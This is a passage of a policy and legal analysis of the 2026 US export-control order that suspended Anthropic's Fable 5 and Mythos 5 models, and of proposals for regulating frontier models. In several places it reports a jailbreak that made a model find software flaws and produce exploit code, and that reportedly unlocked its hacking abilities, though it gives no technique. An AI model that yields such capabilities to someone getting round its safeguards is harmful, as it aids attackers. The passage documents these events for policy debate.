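BIS was not enforcing the only control list entry for model weights, so Lutnick needed a legal basis outside the list. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on the military intelligence services of certain countries, and section 4817(b)(1), on interim controls for emerging technologies.

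Neither fits the order well. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. But the licence requirement also covered a hospital in Norway. Section 744.22 covers the risk of diversion, so the government could argue that someone in Norway might use the models on behalf of Chinese intelligence. Lutnick gave no facts to support this, and the Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

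Section 4817 suits a worldwide requirement better because it depends on the technology rather than the user. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The department had not announced a public comment process to identify these models as an emerging technology.

Mayer Brown also notes that the department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Another dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government over this question on 23 June.

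### Two accounts of the risk

The government has not published its evidence. The most detailed version of its case comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar version that an unnamed senior official gave to Fox Business. Anthropic's side comes from the company's two public statements, the first being *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), and from an unnamed person close to the company who spoke to Reuters.

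| Point in dispute | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the jailbreak | It made a cyber weapon operable (Sacks) | It revealed minor software flaws that other public models also find (the company, from its own tests) |
| Events before the letter | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and it refused (Sacks) | Officials contacted the company on the day of the letter (the unnamed person) and gave it only verbal evidence (the company) |
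| Anthropic's conduct | "Recklessness" that damaged the government's trust (the unnamed official) | It had tested the safeguards with the government before release (the company) and had the government's approval (the unnamed person) |

Anthropic's description of the jailbreak changed slightly. On 12 June it wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It added that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

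If those tests are right, attackers could already get elsewhere everything the jailbreak gave them. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dawn reports that over 80 cybersecurity specialists and managers, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, backed the company in an open letter, though it is not clear how many had seen Amazon's findings. Rasser wrote in late July that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated them.

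The tests also do not resolve the government's broader worry. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A minor jailbreak three days after release might mean that more serious ones would follow. Anthropic thought someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful capabilities, although nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. Anthropic relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and on monitoring users to stop attacks quickly. It objected that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no frontier developer could release a new model.

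Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. But later that month, DW reports, the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This suggests officials were worried about more than one company, though only Anthropic received a legal order.

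### Partial permission and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown, according to the person who spoke to Reuters. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its central provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to entities named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies.

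Unlike the Entity List, which names users who need a licence, the annex named users who did not. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of the named institutions and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check their nationalities before giving them access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. Mythos 5 therefore came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because it had a small number of known customers, whereas Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public.

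Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the annex at any time. Axios said it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Semafor reported that one concern was unrelated to the jailbreak. The government believed Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider.

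The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The company says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

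Officials cannot have required perfect safeguards, since Anthropic still maintained that these were probably impossible. They have not said publicly what standard they applied, so other developers cannot tell from this case how strong their safeguards need to be.

### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties had asked for such a standard. On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the public notice process in section 4817, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models, including ones anyone can download, had the same capability. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what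 would lead them to restore access, and whether other developers should expect similar letters.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some questions about the order at a House hearing on 14 July. In his prepared statement (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*), he asked for more money for enforcement and did not mention Anthropic. According to S&P Global, he confirmed under questioning that the order had not gone through an interagency review.

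When Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's reported warning, Kessler would not confirm it. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

His answer is hard to assess without CAISI's findings. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Even if the company's summary is accurate, CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter, or officials may have thought that strong safeguards were still not enough for this model.

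*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the order as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Jayapal was concerned about ad hoc enforcement. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

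Another Democrat, Ami Bera, doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, had drawn the same conclusion a month earlier, telling Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the letter to Anthropic showed the voluntary regime was mandatory in practice. However, Anthropic says it gave the government a chance to test Fable 5's safeguards before release and received the letter anyway, so taking part does not guarantee that a developer will avoid a letter.

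When asked whether the administration would issue public rules for evaluating frontier models across the industry, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen." BIS appears not to have issued any such rules, or another letter restricting a model, by early December 2026, though it does not have to publish its letters.

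## The case for using existing catch-all powers on frontier AI

In 2023, CSET proposed using catch-all controls to stop people using AI to help foreign weapons programmes. It hoped that relying on existing law would prevent regulatory overreach. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic three years later, he went much further by requiring a licence for every foreign user of two models.

BIS officials defend that wider use of the power. Loveless, an export lawyer, also defends it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and calls the government's case persuasive. Chris McGuire, the former official who discussed the order with Schneider, wants to limit Chinese companies' access to American models because Chinese AI developers use them to speed up their own research. But he criticises how the administration acted in June.

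### Why a list entry is hard to write

The United States tried listing model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which officials spent a year discussing, according to McGuire. BIS never enforced the entry and has since removed it. The multilateral export control regimes offer little help. SIPRI finds that how their standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation, and that many governments are unsure how to apply them nationally.

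It is also unclear what a control-list entry should measure. Range and payload indicate fairly well how dangerous a rocket is, but no agreed parameter does this for an AI model. The Diffusion Rule counted the operations used in training. That count would be the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, even though the government allowed one to return before the other. The government also changed its view of the risk when researchers found a jailbreak, and again after Anthropic trained a new filter, though the underlying model stayed the same.

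Schneider compares frontier models with fighter jets. A government knows a jet's speed and range years before it decides who may buy one, but testers cannot find everything a model can do before many more people start using it. Officials therefore need a power they can use after release. Congress appears to have wanted to give them some of this flexibility, since Cremean writes that policymakers deliberately drafted ECRA broadly, with emerging technologies in mind.

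Letters suit this purpose because they take effect at once, and they may work better for frontier AI than for most other industries. A letter binds only its recipient, but McGuire counts just three companies at the AI frontier, so officials could send one to each.

The main objection is that a series of letters can turn into a policy nobody designed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, accepts that events often move faster than rulemaking, but warns that each decision becomes a precedent and that together these precedents begin to work like a rule. McGuire worries that developers will have less reason to invest in new models if they expect a shutdown whenever someone finds a flaw in a powerful one.

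McGuire also offers the partial reply that published rules are not very predictable either. The Biden administration had to keep updating its controls, and companies complained each time. This is a good argument against permanent thresholds, but it doesn't show that the rules should be private. BIS could announce its criteria in advance and still use letters to apply them quickly.

Kessler's testimony showed that officials also see letters as a way to make developers take part in voluntary review. Critics reply that this makes the review compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June executive order as involuntary preapproval in practice, citing the action on Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly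 finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. McGuire largely agrees with the critics' description but thinks models this powerful need regulation.

### The CSET proposal

CSET observed that most discussion of AI and export controls concerned lists of items and lists of companies. Compliance specialists also knew about end-use controls, which CSET thought already covered much of what worried people about AI. Its argument has four steps:

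1. An AI model is software or technology, so the rules on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses apply to an American model even if it is unlisted. An exporter needs a licence if it knows of such a use.
2. If the exporter does not know, BIS can inform it that the transaction needs a licence. BIS can also inform a foreign company that plans to pass on an American model.
3. Section 744.6 restricts US persons' support for these weapons even if the model is foreign or anyone can download it.
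4. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) separately restrict "defense services", which include helping a foreign person develop or use a weapon on the US Munitions List. They too apply even if the AI itself is uncontrolled.

The third step also has a constitutional advantage. An order not to publish a model could be a prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it happens), which the First Amendment rarely allows. CSET argues that section 744.6 avoids this problem because it restricts work for a weapons programme and leaves people free to publish software.

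Suppose a missile design bureau in a country covered by the American missile rules is developing a rocket with a range of 400 km. It approaches an American AI company whose model is unpublished and not on any control list.

| What happens | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau asks for a copy of the model for "simulations" and will not explain further | EAR guidance on red flags | The company must resolve its suspicions before sending anything |
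| The bureau says the simulations are for the rocket | Section 744.3 | The company needs a licence |
| The bureau orders a copy from the company's foreign distributor, which knows nothing about the rocket | A BIS notice under section 744.3 | The distributor needs a licence once BIS informs it |
| The bureau downloads a Chinese model and asks the company's engineers to adapt it for the rocket | Section 744.6 | The engineers and the company need a licence for the work |
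| The engineers also offer to train the bureau's staff to design the rocket with the model | ITAR | They need the State Department's permission |
| The bureau hires a Chinese company instead, with no American staff or technology | None | Nobody needs a US licence |

CSET expects BIS to refuse a licence in a case like the distributor's. The fourth row shows why section 744.6 matters for AI. The EAR generally exempt published software, so the government cannot stop the bureau from downloading the Chinese model, but section 744.6 lets the government stop Americans from helping the bureau use the model.

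The same section might apply if the bureau sent questions to the American company's model over the internet. Lawyers dispute whether that is an export, but "support" includes any service that a US person knows may assist the missile programme, so the company could need a licence even if it exported nothing. The model's answers could also contain controlled technical data. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the question of how export controls apply to such outputs as largely unaddressed.

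CSET concedes that existing powers leave gaps. They do not cover the foreign company in the last row, work done entirely within the United States without any foreign person, or a supplier that neither knows about the weapons programme nor has heard from BIS. If the weapons bureau opened an account through a front company with a convincing story, the AI company would have no duty to apply for a licence until someone discovered the connection.

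The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods that inspectors can track by serial number. Section 744.6 partly avoids this problem because it applies to the engineers, whom officials can identify and prosecute even if they cannot trace the software. It does not help when nobody has identified the customer.

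The weapons rules in CSET's first step do not mention hacking, the main public concern about Fable 5, and Lutnick relied on the military intelligence rule instead. CSET suggested using the wider power over US persons that Congress granted in December 2022, which it thought would be useful if officials could not define clear technical thresholds for AI. Even that power would cover foreign governments' hackers but not ordinary criminals.

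### Sparing harmless users

Adding a model to a control list would burden thousands of ordinary customers to stop a few dangerous ones. An end-use control would apply to a missile bureau but not to a hospital in Norway.

BIS gave a similar reason for the November rule on data centres, saying it wanted to promote American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while protecting national security. A Norwegian bank can rent as many chips under that rule as it could before.

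The June order cut off everyone, including harmless users such as the hospital. According to CEPA, a research institute in Washington, the order hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. Lawfare reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare also expects the loss of trust to be difficult to repair.

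Supporters can reply that these costs came from the order's breadth and that an end-use control can be narrower. Lutnick's second letter, which exempted named users of Mythos 5, supports this argument, but that model had few customers. If Lutnick had restricted only foreign military intelligence services, Anthropic would have had to find their agents among all the users of Fable 5. An end-use control can spare harmless customers only if the supplier can tell them apart from dangerous ones, which is much harder after a public release.

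McGuire expects governments to deal with this by releasing models in tiers, first to the US government and leading American companies, and later to close allies. Countries already share their most advanced weapons this way. He thinks allies will accept it because even delayed access to American models is better than relying on Chinese ones. Allies would still have to wait, even though they are harmless users.

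### Acting on secret information

Publishing intelligence about a customer could reveal the source and warn the customer. A letter lets officials stop the sale while telling only the supplier.

This argument may apply to the June order. According to Hoefer, one news report suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it by training another model on its answers. Anthropic might not have been able to detect this itself. But Hoefer notes that the report relied on a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

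Secrecy can also hide weak evidence. Lawrence reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. That would be far more dangerous than the few minor software flaws Anthropic described, but outsiders cannot check either account. Hoefer adds that when officials decide in private on disputed facts, it is hard to tell even what kind of danger they think justifies a control.

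The need for secrecy is a better reason to keep evidence from the public than from the company. A person close to Anthropic told Lawrence that in their first call, officials asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes but gave no details. Officials say the company dismissed their concerns. If the concern was a jailbreak, Anthropic needed the details to fix it, and officials could have supplied them in confidence.

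### Capabilities that cannot be recalled

Hoefer sums up the case for acting early: "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." By the time officials can prove that a model gives an adversary something new, the adversary may already have it. Hoefer thinks the government could reasonably act before it is certain, but does not conclude that it should restrict every model with a dangerous capability. Loveless similarly describes the June order as a conservative move in which officials stop the export first and settle the technical questions later.

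The argument depends on the premise that the government can withdraw a restriction that proves unnecessary but may not be able to undo a release that proves dangerous. Lutnick, for example, withdrew restrictions on 30 June after BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

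This reasoning is strongest for published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control, and the company shut the model down within hours. It could not recall what users had already obtained, such as newly found software flaws, attack code or answers for training another model. Those losses could be serious, but they build up with use, which Anthropic can monitor. The case for acting before anyone has proof is therefore weaker for a hosted model than for one whose developer is about to publish the weights.

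McGuire cannot see how the government could permit an open-source model as capable as Mythos if its approach to Fable 5 was right. But the government has no authority over Chinese developers, who make most of the capable open-weight models, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. If that gap holds, then sometime between October 2026 and January 2027 anyone could download a model with hacking abilities like those of the models Anthropic released in June. American controls on closed models can delay access to such abilities but probably cannot prevent it.

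A delay of a few months may still be useful. McGuire thinks that if software makers use advanced AI to test their products before release, defenders could gain the advantage over hackers. He is less hopeful about biological weapons, because defences against them include physical equipment that takes longer to distribute. A delay also gives governments time to write better rules. But it helps only if defenders can use the models in the meantime, and the June order cut off many defenders too.

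The Transformer opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the order did not improve safety and calls export controls the government's "fastest and least answerable instrument". Supporters of the order can point to Anthropic's new filter and its promise of earlier access to future models. Anthropic might have offered both without an order, but the two sides disagree about whether the company had first refused to fix the problem.

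## The case for published criteria or no model controls

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), ECRA requires export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", but also flexible. The June letter was flexible, but a developer preparing a new model that month could not look up whether it would need a licence. Meanwhile, Anthropic's competitors kept selling models that, by Anthropic's tests, could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5.

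People who object to this lack of legal certainty and equal treatment disagree about the remedy. Some would put models on the control list, some want Congress to pass a licensing law, and others would leave models out of export law.

### Listing model weights

The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the US control list, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and so would foreign companies that produced them on chips made with American technology. Officials would normally have refused licences except for 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those places or in the United States could have used a licence exception if they stored the weights securely, as King & Spalding's *Department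 of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains.

The entry excluded published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. The entry also excluded closed models less capable than the best open model, because anyone planning to misuse AI could download the open model instead.

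Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it is better than any open model:

| What the developer does | Licence needed under 4E091? |
|---|---|
| Sends a copy of the weights to a bank in Brazil | Yes, and officials would presume to refuse it |
| Stores a copy in its own secure data centre in Norway | No, because the licence exception applies |
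| Lets a Canadian employee on a work visa handle the weights in California | No. Employees of American companies are exempt |
| Lets a hospital in Norway use the model over the internet | No. The entry covers only the weights |
| Publishes the weights | No |

The June order required a licence for both the Canadian employee and the Norwegian hospital. The list entry was therefore much narrower and would not have kept Fable 5 from the public.

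BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for performance. Researchers had found that, for a given design, models trained with more operations generally perform better. Developers also set a budget of operations before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a licence. Take a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, which is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

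20,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run can check whether a model meets a compute threshold. A competitor using the same cluster for the same length of time would get the same answer, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is.

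But the threshold goes out of date quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches it in 29 days, so a threshold meant for frontier models soon covers ordinary ones. BIS had partly allowed for this by excluding closed models that were no better than the best open one. If someone released an open model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the developer's model in the table would no longer need a licence.

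BIS made no similar allowance for better algorithms, which let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. It said only that it would consider other measures when they became available. A model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have been unlisted however good it was at hacking, and a developer could have chosen that number to keep its model unlisted, as the rocket maker chose a range of 295 km. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth of the number in the Diffusion Rule.

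Nobody had to comply with 4E091, because the Commerce Department announced a few days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

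For 18 months, the regulations contained a licence requirement for model weights that officials had said they would not enforce. During that time, officials imposed a much broader requirement on Anthropic by letter. Published criteria give companies little certainty if officials can suspend them with a press release and impose requirements by letter instead.

Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, defended the rule's thresholds while officials were preparing to replace the rule. He thought the thresholds, though imperfect, were a basis for a transparent system, and proposed refining it by sorting models into tiers by risk and intended use. Critics object that such a system is too rigid, because officials would have to revise the tiers constantly and could not use them to respond to a new jailbreak. Supporters could accept emergency letters as a supplement,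 but would then need to limit when officials may send them.

### Two tests for a dangerous capability

Officials could instead test directly what a model can do. Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when the result justifies a restriction. Under a capability test, a sensitive ability is enough, even if other models have it too. Under an incremental-risk test, the model must let an adversary do materially more than tools available elsewhere already allow.

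Suppose a new model can find a certain type of flaw in banking software, and so can five public models. Officials could restrict the new model under the capability test but not under the incremental test. If no other model could find that type of flaw, both tests would allow a restriction.

The incremental test keeps controls rare and avoids imposing costs on American companies and their allies when a determined adversary could get the same help from another model. But officials need detailed, current knowledge of every other model in the world to apply it, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity. Officials using this test may also recognise a new danger too late. The capability test is easier to administer and lets officials act earlier, but almost every frontier model has some ability they could call sensitive. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the capability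 test because it is easier, whether or not it is better.

The incremental test has another weakness. If five developers release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the other four. Officials would have to assess the five together, or restrict the first developer to reach a new capability and leave later developers unrestricted once that capability is common. The second approach is consistent, but the first developer is unlikely to see it as equal treatment.

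The Diffusion Rule combined the two tests crudely. It used the number of operations as a proxy for capability, and it excluded models no better than the best open one, so the control covered only models that added to what was already openly available.

If Anthropic's results were right, neither test supports how the government acted in June. The jailbreak added nothing to what other models offered, so the order failed the incremental test. Under the capability test, officials should have restricted the other models too. The government's best reply is that worse jailbreaks might unlock the abilities of Mythos 5. That is an incremental argument, and officials could have tested it, since CAISI already evaluates frontier models before release and has examined what they can do without safeguards. Hoefer points out that officials have no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

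### A licensing law

Congress could set such a standard. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework behind the June order plausible, but he thinks Congress should provide meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Rasser also describes an agency that could run the process.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published his own proposal on 10 June, two days before the letter. He warned that early government action on AI was at least a year behind the technology. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". He would also let the government block a model, but only for risks in four areas. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* lists these as biological weapons, cybersecurity,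 control over AI systems and automated research.

Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it to some congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms.

| | Who can restrict a model | What they must show | Protection against error or abuse |
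|---|---|---|---|
| June order | The Commerce Department, by letter | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, or that the model is an emerging technology | Very limited access to the courts |
| Rasser's agency | An independent review agency | A finding that independent experts have validated, set out in writing | Orders lapse if officials miss deadlines, and courts can review them |
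| Amodei's essay | The government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas, in light of a third party's assessment | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The court decides without deferring to the department |

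Rasser's agency would review every frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat later, it would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, and would have to justify it in writing within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer might have to fix the problem and monitor users.
- If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could require narrower access and better logging.
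- If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, it could restrict access temporarily.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

This system would have led to a fix and closer monitoring if Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak was right, and to restrictions or an emergency order if David Sacks's was. The agency would have had to find out which was right before choosing a response.

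A statute might also hold up better in court than a letter. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs. If judges apply it to AI, new legislation may be the only secure basis for restricting models.

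Critics of a review agency worry that industry or politicians would capture it. Rasser replies that the government acted in June on a private report from one company's chief executive about another company's product, which is already close to capture. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it publicly instead of through industry fees, and make Congress renew its mandate periodically. The agency would also need far more money than CAISI, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. By one estimate, a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year.

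The other common objection is that a 30-day review could delay every release, although Rasser expects most of the review to overlap with tests that developers already run. He argues that 72 hours would be enough in an emergency because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had. This seems reasonable for a jailbreak that officials can reproduce, but less so for a suspicion that a foreign group is secretly copying a model.

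### Criticism of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's bill would require the government to prove its case before a neutral judge, which it did not have to do in June. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the Commerce Department would almost certainly have lost under the bill. Even if Sacks's account is right, the department would have needed evidence of imminent, very large-scale damage.

Many advocates of AI safety think this protects developers too well. They prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects their main criticisms:

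- Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The FRONTIER Act has standards and licences for evaluators.
- A judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
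- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

The last criticism applies beyond this bill. Detailed criteria in a statute give companies certainty, but they can become as outdated as a compute threshold and are harder to change. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Congress could do this by setting the procedure and the right of appeal in the statute and letting an agency update the technical tests after public comment.

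Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after an unpredictable government targeted it. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the text on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted Congress to pass. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, because offering a weak text as a starting point suggests that the company would accept a weak law.

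Advocates of legislation also have to explain what officials should do until a law passes. The FRONTIER Act was still before Congress in October, and disputes over evaluators and state laws could delay any bill. In the meantime, the government has only voluntary review and the powers it used in June.

### Keeping models out of export law

The R Street Institute thinks export controls are the wrong tool for AI models that people use online. It would have developers fix jailbreaks like any other software vulnerability rather than withdraw the product. It reports that the jailbreak technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. In the institute's view, a control based on real security concerns would apply to the whole industry. Once the government has used a letter in this way, any later administration can use one against a company it finds inconvenient.

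The cybersecurity experts who signed the open letter in June argued that restricting the best models hurt defenders without denying much to attackers. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders used several other models for the same work every day. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes their request for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. The signatories thus opposed this restriction but not government assessment of models. The R Street Institute also wants durable and predictable rules of some kind.

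Bracy also interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He would regulate the harms AI causes in each sector, and wants independent testing so that nobody has to rely on developers' blog posts. Under this approach, regulators could act against a bank or hospital that used a model dangerously, but would struggle to act against an anonymous hacker.

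Opponents of model controls have a precedent in encryption. In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition, and companies could usually export mass-market products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, needed only three and a half hours to find one by trying keys on about 250 computers. American companies had to sell weak products abroad while foreign competitors could offer stronger ones. In January 2000 the government dropped most of these limits and let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review.

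Programmers had also challenged the controls in court, with mixed results:

- In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge rejected a challenge from Philip Karn, who could freely export a book containing encryption code but needed a licence for a disk with the same code.
- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the source code in the case was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that the rules lacked firm deadlines and proper judicial review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it did so.
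- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still regulate code for what it does, if its interest is strong enough.

The objections in *Bernstein* closely resemble the complaints about the June letter, which also gave officials wide discretion and had no expiry date. But the case concerned a mathematician who wanted to publish his own code, whereas Anthropic was selling a service and had not published anything. The reasoning in *Junger* may not apply even to published models, because programmers read source code to learn from it, and nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights in the same way. Hoefer, by contrast, thinks the encryption dispute settled that governments can control intangible code.

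The encryption controls are therefore better evidence about policy than about constitutional law. They show that a numerical limit can become useless within a few years and that a restriction can leave ordinary users less secure. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws can help both defenders fix them and attackers exploit them.

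Critics say this approach leaves the government with no way to stop a dangerous release. If CAISI found that a new model could reliably shut down power grids, and the developer still wanted to release it, officials could ask for a delay under the voluntary framework. If the developer refused, officials might have to wait for an attack and then prosecute the attackers. Informal pressure might still work, since OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to. But a request is even harder to challenge in court than a letter.

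Congress could lessen this drawback by exempting only services open to the general public and keeping the older controls on weapons programmes. A missile design bureau would still need a licence for a private copy of an American model, and American engineers would need one to help the bureau. But officials could not cut off every foreign user of a public service, even if the danger came from the service itself.

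## Whether remote use of a model is an export

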